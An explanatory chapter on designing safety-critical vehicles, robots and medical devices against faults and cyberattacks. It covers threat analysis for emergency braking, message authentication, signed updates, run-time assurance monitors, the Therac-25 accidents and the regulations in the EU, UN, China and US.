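### Why early choices matter

The evidence is mixed on whether a software mistake costs many times more to fix after release than during design, as engineers often say. In 2016 Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects and found no consistent sign that problems took longer to fix when developers dealt with them later. Hardware is different because a mechanic has to repeat the change on every car.

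A network's layout is hard to change later. Many of a car's control computers communicate over a CAN bus, a shared cable on which every computer receives every message. A classic CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, and a code that proves who sent it might take up four of them. If the designers have filled all eight bytes with sensor readings, adding the code later means spreading the readings over more messages, and the bus may not have room for the extra messages.

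Software can sometimes make up for missing hardware, for instance by getting more out of the same camera. But an update cannot enable a car without radar, such as many Teslas built since 2021, to measure distance by radio. It also cannot protect a secret key in a chip that lets any program read its memory.

A single overlooked path is enough for an attacker only if every step along it works. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system over the mobile network. They replaced the program on a chip that connected this system to the CAN bus, then sent messages that interfered with the transmission and, at low speed, the brakes. The chip accepted the new program without checking who had written it. Such a check would have stopped this attack, even with the other weaknesses still there.

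Threats also change after release. A car may be on the road for 15 years, and designers can't build in a defence against every attack that will be developed in that time. This is a reason to design the car so that it can be updated. After the Jeep demonstration, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and owners had to install the correction from a USB stick or visit a dealer. The mobile operator could act faster, by blocking the connection that the researchers had used.

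### A threat analysis of automatic emergency braking

Designers can't defend equally against everything, so they need a way to rank threats. For cars, the usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains its terms. An asset is anything of value, such as a component or a message. A damage scenario is a harmful outcome for a road user, a threat scenario is what could cause it, and an attack path is the series of deliberate steps that brings about the threat scenario. Analysts rate how feasible each path is and how severe the damage would be, combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide how to respond.

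Berdich and Groza apply this to automatic emergency braking in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*. In their example, a camera and radar unit sends the distance and relative speed of obstacles to a driver-assistance computer. If a collision is close, that computer sends a message over the CAN bus to the computer that controls the brakes. The table traces that message. The ratings are from their paper, which treats unwanted braking and cancelled braking as one damage scenario.

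| Step | False braking | Missed braking: altered message | Missed braking: blocked message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The braking request | The braking request | The braking request |
| Damage | The car brakes on a clear road and the vehicle behind hits it | The car doesn't brake and hits a pedestrian | Emergency braking is unavailable |
| Threat | An intruder forges a request | An intruder changes a request to "no braking" | An intruder floods the bus with messages |
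| Attack path | Mobile connection, then the CAN bus | Mobile connection, then the CAN bus | Mobile connection, then the CAN bus |
| Feasibility | High | High | High |
| Impact | Severe | Severe | Moderate |
| Risk | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Treatment | Authenticate the message | Authenticate the message | Detect the flood, warn the driver, restore the signal |

Berdich and Groza calculate the risk as

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F*,

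where *I* is the impact and *F* the feasibility. Severe impact and high feasibility both count as 2, so the risk is 5. A moderate impact counts as 1, which gives 3.

The moderate rating for a blocked message is debatable. Berdich and Groza reason that a warning light can tell the driver that the function has failed, and the driver can still brake. That is reasonable if the warning comes minutes before a hazard, but emergency braking matters most when the driver has failed to react, and a flood that begins at that moment leaves no time for a warning. In a driverless car nobody would see the warning, and a severe rating would raise the risk from 3 to 5. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues argue more generally in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that threat-analysis methods designed for conventional vehicles fall short for automated ones.

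Berdich and Groza list eight ways to reach the braking message. They rate the feasibility of attack as high for the mobile connection and the diagnostic connector under the dashboard, medium for the USB port, and low for the other five, which include malware and corrupted updates. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains that when several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the highest rating. Securing the diagnostic connector alone therefore leaves the risk at 5. Securing the mobile connection as well lowers it to 4, and adding the USB port lowers it to 3.

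Authenticating messages is more efficient, because most of these paths end with a forged message on the bus. It fails only when the attacker controls a computer that holds the key, which malware or a corrupted update might allow.

### How far to trust the scores

Analysts can work out how feasible an attack is by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the standard's example scale, on which a total of up to 13 points means high feasibility and 25 or more means very low.

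Suppose experts need almost six months and restricted documents, but no special access or equipment, to find a way in through the mobile connection. The time counts for 17 points, the expertise for 6 and the documents for 3. The total of 26 means that feasibility is very low, and the standard's example matrix puts a severe threat with very low feasibility at risk 2.

Then somebody publishes a tool that automates the attack. A moderately skilled person can now carry it out in less than a day, for a total of 3 points. Feasibility becomes high and the risk rises to 5, although nothing in the car has changed. The manufacturer therefore has to keep revising its threat analysis.

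The ratings also depend on who makes them. Berdich and Groza rate an attack through the diagnostic connector as highly feasible because cheap plug-in devices are common. Della Monica, Munjal and colleagues rate the feasibility of tampering with the engine and transmission controls through the same connector as medium in *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025). Marques and colleagues used a database of attack patterns and got a risk of 3 for a forged Bluetooth signal that switches off a car's headlamps, while the standard's example gives 4.

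A difference of one risk level matters if it decides whether a manufacturer fixes a problem. Della Monica and colleagues identified 99 threats to an emergency braking system and classed 4 percent as critical. They proposed protections against high and medium risks and accepted the low and very low ones. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* says a manufacturer that accepts a risk based on assumptions has to record its reasons. The manufacturer should also monitor whether those reasons still hold, as the example of the published tool shows.

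The standard also allows a manufacturer to avoid a risk by dropping the function, or to share the risk, for instance with an insurer. Berdich and Groza reject both options for emergency braking. Dropping the function would remove a protection that saves lives, and insurance doesn't prevent deaths.

The risk score doesn't include an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, so a risk of 5 doesn't mean that attacks are frequent. Berdich and Groza wrote that attacks on vehicles had so far been only demonstrations. The scores are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they can't be compared with a rate of deaths per mile.

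### What each protection stops

Della Monica and colleagues identified radar spoofing as a critical threat. Their proposed measures include encrypting the radar's communications, which protects the messages it sends inside the car. Encryption doesn't stop a roadside transmitter from deceiving the radar, which would measure the false echo and then encrypt and authenticate the result as its own. Designers need to match each protection to a particular step of the attack.

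| Protection | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | A forged or altered braking request | A false echo that the real radar reports |
| Signed updates | A program from anyone but the manufacturer | A mistake in the manufacturer's own program |
| Separated networks | A braking request from the entertainment system | Misuse of messages that may cross between networks |
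| Least privilege | A compromised map program that tries to brake | A compromised program with permission to brake |
| Plausibility limits | An obstacle that jumps 30 metres in a tenth of a second | A false obstacle that moves realistically |
| Diverse sensors | A false signal aimed at one kind of sensor | Consistent false signals aimed at several |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it helps investigators find the cause | An intruder who can erase the log |
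| Independent fallback | Loss or takeover of the main computer | An attack on something that both share, such as power |

To authenticate a message, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and sends the code with it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker guessing 100 times a second would need about 16 months to make that many guesses.

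An attacker could instead record a genuine braking request and resend it later with its valid code. The sender therefore includes a counter when calculating the code, and the receiver rejects messages with old counts. Berdich and Groza criticise an industry standard for in-car messages because its profiles transmit only eight, four or no bits of this counter. Eight bits allow 256 values, so they put the chance that a replayed message matches at one in 256. An attacker who sent 100 messages a second would succeed within a few seconds.

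That estimate is too pessimistic if both computers keep a longer counter and transmit only its last bits. The code on an old message was calculated from a different full count, so the receiver rejects it even if the last bits match. The designers have to keep the two counters synchronised, including after a flat battery.

Separating networks and giving each component only the access it needs (least privilege) limit how far an intruder can get. A gateway, a computer between two networks, can let the entertainment system read the car's speed but block any braking request it sends. The Jeep was meant to have this kind of separation, but attackers could reprogram the chip between the two networks from the entertainment side. A gateway therefore needs stronger protection than the networks it separates.

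Plausibility limits use simple physics to detect false sensor readings. If the radar reports an obstacle 50 metres ahead and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the distance a tenth of a second later should be about 49 metres, so a reading of 20 metres is almost certainly wrong. Consistency checks between sensors catch some of the false readings that pass this test, and a certificate of robustness can guarantee that sufficiently small changes to a camera image won't change the model's output.

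Logging can create an attack path. Packt's *Case study using a digital video recorder (DVR)* describes a function that saves 20 seconds of video around each emergency braking event so that investigators can determine responsibility after a crash. They download the video through the USB port or over the mobile connection, which are two of the attack routes Berdich and Groza list. The recorder should therefore be able to send video out but not send anything to the brakes.

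No single protection covers every kind of attack. Rahul Bulusu's review *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of a monitor that checks whether a program is running its proper instructions. The monitor can detect an intruder in the software but not a spoofed sensor, because the program still runs the proper instructions but produces the wrong result from false data.

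### Updates that a car can trust

An attacker who takes control of the update channel can corrupt a whole fleet. Manufacturers usually protect against this with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs the new program with a private key, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key before installing the program. The public key can't create signatures, so an attacker who extracts it from a car still can't forge one.

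An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so the car should check the version as well as the signature and reject any release older than the one installed. If the power fails during installation, the car may be left with an incomplete program. Designers can prevent this by giving the computer enough memory to hold two versions. The car writes the new version beside the old one, switches to it while parked, and goes back if the new version fails its self-test. This memory, too, has to be built in from the start.

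The rule against installing older software versions can conflict with the ability to undo an update. A manufacturer can resolve this by allowing a return only to the immediately preceding version, and only until the new version has passed its tests.

A signature also shows only where a program came from. The Tesla release that caused false braking in October 2021 was genuine. Manufacturers can limit such damage by updating a few cars first. If a flawed release causes an incident in one car in 1,000 each day, installing it in a million cars at once causes about 1,000 incidents on the first day, while starting with 10,000 cars causes about ten. But if the update fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already using, the other 990,000 cars stay exposed during the trial.

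A signature offers no protection if an attacker steals the signing key. Manufacturers can keep the key on an offline machine and require two people to approve each signature. The JRC adds that security has to cover the whole supply chain around the AI components, so a supplier's training data and software need similar care.

### Run-time assurance

Signatures and network separation keep intruders away from a trained model, but the model can still make mistakes on its own. Because nobody can verify the model completely, run-time assurance puts a simple, verified monitor between the model and the machine.

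Engineers begin with a backup controller that is simple enough to analyse, and work out from which states it can always bring the machine to safety. These states form the verified safe set. While the machine is running, the software repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a trained model, proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the worst state that the machine could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
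3. If that state is inside the safe set, the command goes through.
4. If it is outside, the backup controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the safe set, so that control doesn't switch back and forth at the boundary.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, at 7 m/s², so it needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 28.6 metres, to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller could accelerate by up to 3 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car could have covered about two metres and reached 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 29.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the complex controller in charge only if the obstacle is at least 31.5 metres away. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes.

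The proof covers only the backup controller and the monitor, so it holds whatever the complex controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do everything the complex controller can. A backup that can only stop the car is enough where stopping is safe, but not in the fast lane of an expressway.

### A recent test on a robot

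If the verified safe set is too small, the backup controller takes over when there is no danger, but calculating a larger set during operation may take too long. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated safe sets for a range of conditions in advance. The monitor combines these sets during operation to suit the current situation. It can also choose whichever of several backup controllers recovers fastest.

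The researchers tested the system in two kinds of simulation and on a real wheeled robot that follows a path. The complex controller was a model trained to imitate recorded driving. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle. The worst case, almost 150 times the average, matters more because a late decision doesn't protect the system.

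These are good results for a small computer, but "safe" here means that the robot stayed close enough to its path and pointed in roughly the right direction. The safe set did not include pedestrians. A busy street has many more variables, and each one makes the calculation harder.

The monitor also needs protection from the software it supervises. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a neural network on an ordinary operating system that they assumed an intruder could break into. The monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors ran on the same chip, but software isolated them from that operating system. If the network's output was unsafe or late, the backup took over. The researchers tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the backup prevented failures caused by the network.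 A fault in the shared chip could still disable the network, the monitor and the backup together.

Some designs use a filter that corrects unsafe commands instead of handing over control, which can leave the main controller in charge for longer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter, based on barrier functions, on an F-16 jet. Jäger and colleagues warn that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which makes the movement jerky and wears out motors.

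### When the monitor is deceived too

In the braking example, suppose the obstacle is 25 metres away but a spoofed radar reports 60. The monitor calculates correctly from the false distance and lets the complex controller continue. Its proof is still valid, but it assumes the measured distance is correct.

A margin helps against accidental errors. If the radar can be wrong by up to two metres, the monitor can require 33.5 metres instead of 31.5. But an attacker can falsify the distance by more than two metres, and no margin helps if the attacker removes the obstacle from the data altogether.

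An attacker can also use the monitor to stop the car by creating a false obstacle. The monitor detects that the car is about to leave the safe set and triggers the backup to brake. Making the monitor harder to trigger would reduce false stops but make it more likely to miss real hazards, as with any braking threshold.

The best remedy is to give the monitor a sensor that the complex controller doesn't use and that works on a different principle. For a robot arm, this could be a laser scanner that feeds the safety controller directly. This is more expensive for a car, because a sensor good enough to override the others at motorway speed costs about as much as they do. A cheaper monitor can still enforce limits that depend on few outside measurements, such as a maximum speed, using speed readings from the wheels.

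### Two channels that fail together

Designers often add a second channel so that one can fail without harm. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other as well, such as a shared power supply. The chance of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.0001, or one in 200,000. That is 500 times as likely as the first calculation suggests.

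| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| 5% | About 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

Under the table's assumption that a common cause disables every channel, adding a third channel barely reduces the risk, while halving the share of failures that have a common cause halves it. Designers should usually spend money on a separate power supply or a different kind of sensor before they buy another copy of the same sensor.

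Testing can hardly establish that two channels are independent. By the rule used earlier for crash-free miles, it would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the channels are independent, by listing everything they share.

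The figure of one in 10,000 applies to demands that arise by chance, but an attacker chooses the demand. The relevant figure is then the probability that the second channel fails once the attacker has defeated the first. If both channels run the same program, that probability is close to 100 percent, because the input that defeats one will defeat the other.

Using different channels helps, but far less than the multiplication suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capable attacker has a 30 percent chance of deceiving the radar and, if that succeeds, a 20 percent chance of also deceiving the camera. The chance of deceiving both is 6 percent. That is much lower than 30 percent but 6 million times higher than one in 100 million, and the attacker can try more than once.

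### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 is the standard historical example of a protection that shared the weaknesses of the system it protected. It was a conventional computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed three of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events.

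The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target in its path, it could kill the patient.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks, circuits that kept the beam off when the settings didn't match. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this job to software, so the same computer set up the beam and checked the set-up.

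In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed the letter for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the one for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine combined settings from both modes. It stopped with an unexplained error message, "Malfunction 54". Such messages were so common that operators were used to pressing a key to continue, and this one did. The patient probably received about 100 times the planned dose. Less than a month later, a second patient in Tyler suffered a similar overdose.

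Another fault could make the software skip a safety check. The software used a one-byte number to record whether it still had to check the turntable, and zero meant that no check was necessary. A routine added one to the number each time it ran. One byte can hold only 256 values, so the number returned to zero on every 256th run. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed a button when the number was zero, and the software skipped the check.

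After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same editing fault in the software of the older Therac-20. When students there entered unusual sequences, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, but its hardware interlocks kept the beam off, so nobody was overdosed. The fault had probably been there for years, and users had taken it for a nuisance.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. It had no real basis for either number. AECL eventually added independent hardware protections, which also protect against undiscovered software faults.

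Hardware can fail too, and a modern safety controller may well contain software. The protection's independence from the program it has to stop is the important property. Nobody attacked a Therac-25, but an intruder who controlled its computer would have controlled the treatment and most of the checks on it.

### When safety and security conflict

Security often requires refusing commands from people who can't prove their identity, while safety may require that anyone nearby can act. If a person with an implanted heart device collapses far from home, the emergency doctor won't have a password for it. But a device that needs no password is also open to attackers. In 2008 Halperin and colleagues showed in a laboratory that someone with radio equipment could change an implanted defibrillator's settings and make it deliver a shock.

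Designers should therefore estimate how many deaths a lock would cause. If 10,000 patients a year need emergency access to a type of device, and a lock causes a fatal delay for one in 2,000 of them, it causes five deaths a year. The lock is worth having only if it prevents more deaths than that.

Designers can reduce this drawback by giving emergency access only to someone close to the patient. A magnet held over the device switches most pacemakers to a fixed rhythm and stops most defibrillators from giving shocks. A doctor needs no password to do this, but an attacker would have to reach the patient's chest. Designers can also limit emergency access to a few functions. For a bedside pump, the hospital can let any nurse override the lock in an emergency, record who did it and review every case afterwards.

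Patching a system urgently conflicts with the need to retest it after a change. In August 2017 the FDA announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States that someone nearby could have reprogrammed by radio. The FDA knew of no patient harmed in this way. Experience with earlier updates suggested that this one would make about 0.003 percent of the devices stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient accepted it. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctor at their next regular visit, and advised clinics to have a temporary pacemaker at hand for patients who depended on theirs.

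This was sensible because nobody was known to be using the flaw. If attackers had been using it, waiting months for an appointment would have been more dangerous than the update. Manufacturers can make the choice easier by keeping the part that communicates separate from the part that controls the heart, the dose or the brakes. They can then patch the communicating part without changing the other, and mainly need to retest the connection between them. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) proposes a similar way to reduce paperwork, with a risk assessment that engineers can update step by step as the system changes. Until a device is patched, the user can sometimes disconnect it from the network, as the FDA advised for the Contec monitors, if the patient can do without the connection.

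A manual override lets a person act when the software fails, but it also gives an attacker a way around the software. Mechanics need a function that opens the brake valves so they can bleed the brakes, and Miller and Valasek used it to disable the Jeep's brakes. The car allowed this only at low speed, which limited the harm, but the Jeep could still roll into a ditch.

Requiring a physical switch keeps remote attackers out if somebody checks its position, which nobody had done at the plant that Triton hit. Designers can also make some overrides easier to use than others. Anyone beside a factory robot should be able to stop it, but only a trained worker with a key should be able to restart it. This works for machines that are safe to stop. A cooling pump needs the reverse arrangement because stopping it can be dangerous.

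Emergency workers need to be able to move a driverless car, and an impostor may learn how they do it. If the motor controller limited the car to 5 km/h during this override, the car would have at most 1 percent of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. An impostor could still drive it into moving traffic or against a person, so obstacle detection should stay on during the override while it works. If detection has failed, workers still need to be able to move the car, but they should have to walk beside it and hold down a button to keep it moving.

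## What the rules require and how compliance is shown

The rules for safety-critical AI differ mainly in whether the system must have a fallback, whether its manufacturer must plan for deliberate attacks, and whether anyone outside the company checks the result.

A regulation is binding, while a technical standard is usually voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. China uses the word "standard" for both. Chinese standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, and those with the prefix GB/T are recommendations.

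| Rule | Applies from | Must there be a fallback? | Must the maker plan for attack? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | In the EU, July 2022 for new types, July 2024 for all new vehicles | Not covered | Yes | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation 156, software updates | Same dates in the EU | A failed update must leave the vehicle safe | Yes, for updates | Approval authority |
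| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | Yes | Yes, with Regulation 155 | Approval authority |
| China, GB 47955-2026, driver assistance | 1 January 2027 | The driver | Under a separate standard | Track tests, road trials and document review |
| China, GB 44721-2026, automated driving | 1 July 2027 for new types, 1 July 2028 for all | Yes | Under a separate standard | Company assessment, safety case review and tests |
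| US federal vehicle safety standards | In force | No general duty | No general duty | The manufacturer, then NHTSA after sale |
| US medical device law, section 524B | 29 March 2023, for new applications | Depends on the device | Yes | FDA, before sale |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Stop controls and safe failure | Yes | The manufacturer, or an outside body for some safety functions that use machine learning |
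| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Human oversight | Yes | The manufacturer or an outside body, depending on the product |

### Two dates that need explaining

In June 2026, a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected them to take effect about a month later, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

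The forum approved the same rules under two treaties. Members of the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 treaty must consider it under its own procedures but doesn't have to adopt it, so the American vote did not change American law.

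The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start on different dates for two groups. The first group is systems listed by their use, including AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. An amendment in 2026 postponed the duties for this group from August 2026 to December 2027. The second group is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment, and the amendment postponed its duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

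Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to cars, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2024 Act put machinery in the same group as medical devices. The overlap with the Machinery Regulation was disputed in the negotiations over the amendment, so a machine builder needs to check the amended Act rather than the 2024 text.

### Fallback duties on the road

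The UN regulation on driver assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, makes drivers responsible for control at all times and requires them to monitor the road and the system constantly. The manufacturer must help them do so. China's mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, sets requirements for how the car communicates with its driver, what data it records and how users are trained, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

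The UN rules for automated driving distinguish between systems that need a fallback user and systems that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security, a system that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

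The UN text barely specifies where the car should stop. Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and its examples include stopping in the lane. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, notes that manufacturers don't have to report a stop in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other traffic on the way there, as a failure to reach this condition. A car that stopped in the fast lane could therefore count as having completed its fallback. A crash that followed might still be reportable under another heading, but a near miss could go unrecorded.

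China's GB 44721-2026 is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim for the roadside, where it doesn't obstruct traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 car should aim for a safe area, but may stop at the roadside or in its lane instead, depending on how severe the failure is.

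This matters for cars that lose their connection, which may be what happened in Wuhan. The June 2026 draft of the standard required Level 4 systems to manage risks without relying on remote assistance for driving, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. A lost connection doesn't damage a car's brakes, steering or sensors, so it would be hard to argue that it is severe enough to justify stopping in a live lane. This is inferred from the general rule on stopping, and a regulator might read the rule differently.

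Shanghai also requires operators to send staff to a stranded driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, under local rules in force since 30 October 2026, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Its compiler used language models and warns that the guide is not authoritative. With the traffic assumed earlier for a stop in a live lane, about 250 drivers would encounter the car in 15 minutes, and the collision risk would be just over 1 percent, compared with almost 10 percent over two hours. An operator needs enough crews to meet the deadline even on a day when many cars stop at once.

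GB 44721-2026 also requires Level 3 cars to monitor the user. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explains in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026) that the car must check whether the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also judge whether the driver is ready to take over, using at least two indicators, such as whether the eyes are closed or the head is lowered, and complete each assessment within 30 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers a kilometre in that time. A system that used the full 30 seconds could send a takeover request to a driver who had already fallen asleep.

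The United States has no federal rule on how an automated driving system must fall back. Its safety standards mostly describe equipment and how it performs in tests. NHTSA's proposal would drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles designed only for automated driving before the agency has finished its separate rules on driving behaviour. The UN forum, by contrast, adopted the new fallback duties at the same time as it amended about 90 existing regulations, some to allow for vehicles without driver controls.

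The American caution about detailed rules has some merit. A detailed fallback rule written in early 2023 might well have required every robotaxi to pull over after a collision, which is what the Cruise car did with a pedestrian underneath it. A rule should probably require a safe result without specifying the manoeuvre, though being stationary should not be enough to count as safe.

### Fallback duties in medicine and factories

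The FDA sets fallback requirements for particular types of medical device. For insulin pumps that take commands from a separate controller, federal rules require measures that keep the therapy safe when communication is interrupted, lost or restored. The manufacturer must also show that the pump properly handles events such as a blocked tube during the interruption. Driverless cars need a similar requirement for lost connections, but it is easier to write one for a pump because a pump has only a few safe responses.

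The EU Machinery Regulation requires stop controls and control systems in which a fault does not create a hazard. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that they learn, must also not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. A simple monitor outside the trained model can enforce the limit on movement space, as in run-time assurance.

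The international robot standard ISO 10218 is more familiar in the United States and many other countries. Its 2025 revision brought the main requirements for collaborative robots into the standard itself. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can require it by contract and a regulator can refer to it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It doesn't require overseers to have a separate source of information, though the Utah prescription reviews show how important one is.

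### Whether the maker must plan for an attack

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and monitor for new attacks after sale. The threats it lists include counterfeit satellite-positioning messages. The regulation doesn't require the threat analysis method in ISO/SAE 21434.

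Regulation 156 does the same for software updates, which matters for trained models because retraining can change their behaviour everywhere at once. According to a document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't learn while on the road. The manufacturer must validate a retrained model as a new version and deliver it as a controlled update under Regulation 156.

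Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, which leaves a gap for robotaxis because the company running a fleet is a customer. The UK's *UN R155* (2026), a presentation to UN cybersecurity experts, warns that a car could receive unauthorised requests from an operator under attack. The new automated-driving rules permit remote termination of the driving system, so an intruder in an operator's control room might be able to stop many cars. The UK wants manufacturers to identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

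The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 155. NHTSA publishes voluntary advice on cybersecurity, and its power to order recalls covers security flaws that make a vehicle unsafe, such as the 2015 Jeep flaw. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars certain connected-car software with links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027, but doesn't require permitted software to be tested against attacks.

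American law is stricter about medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An applicant must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, show that its processes provide reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components in the device. With that list, a hospital can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw in a common component affects its pumps.

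In guidance issued in June 2025, the FDA says it expects evidence including a threat model and security test results. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the FDA some other way. The law's main weakness is that a monitor cleared before March 2023 can stay in use without meeting these duties until its maker changes it enough to need a new application, and hospitals keep such equipment for many years.

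### Telemedicine software outside the device rules

Much of the software used in remote care is not legally a medical device in the United States. Congress excluded several kinds in 2016:

- software for scheduling, billing and other administration
- most electronic patient records
- software that only stores, transfers or displays data from a device
- wellness apps unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease
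- some decision support for clinicians

Ordinary video-calling software isn't a medical device either. Privacy law still requires a clinic to protect patients' data, but nobody has to show the FDA that an intruder can't alter a reading in software excluded from the definition of a device.

Decision support qualifies for the exclusion only if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Relying on the clinician as the safeguard is sensible when a program cites a dosing table, but less so when a busy doctor sees only a fluent summary of a conversation with a patient.

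The exclusion is for software used by professionals, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients directly. Whether the chatbot is a device depends on what its maker intends it to do, and providing general health information usually doesn't make it one. Utah's agreement with Doctronic can relax state rules on prescribing, but it can't waive federal device law.

### Attacks on machines and models

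The EU Machinery Regulation treats an attack as a safety matter. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the maker must protect safety software against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that software. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

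The regulation doesn't explain how to design a secure plant network, so engineers usually turn to IEC 62443, a family of voluntary standards that divides a plant into zones and controls the connections between them. The standards call for separating safety equipment from the rest of the network, which the Saudi plant hit by Triton had not done well enough. They also define four security levels, from protection against casual mistakes at level 1 to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. The plant's owner chooses the level, so a claim of compliance means little unless it states which level was chosen. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements for robots where an attack could affect safety.

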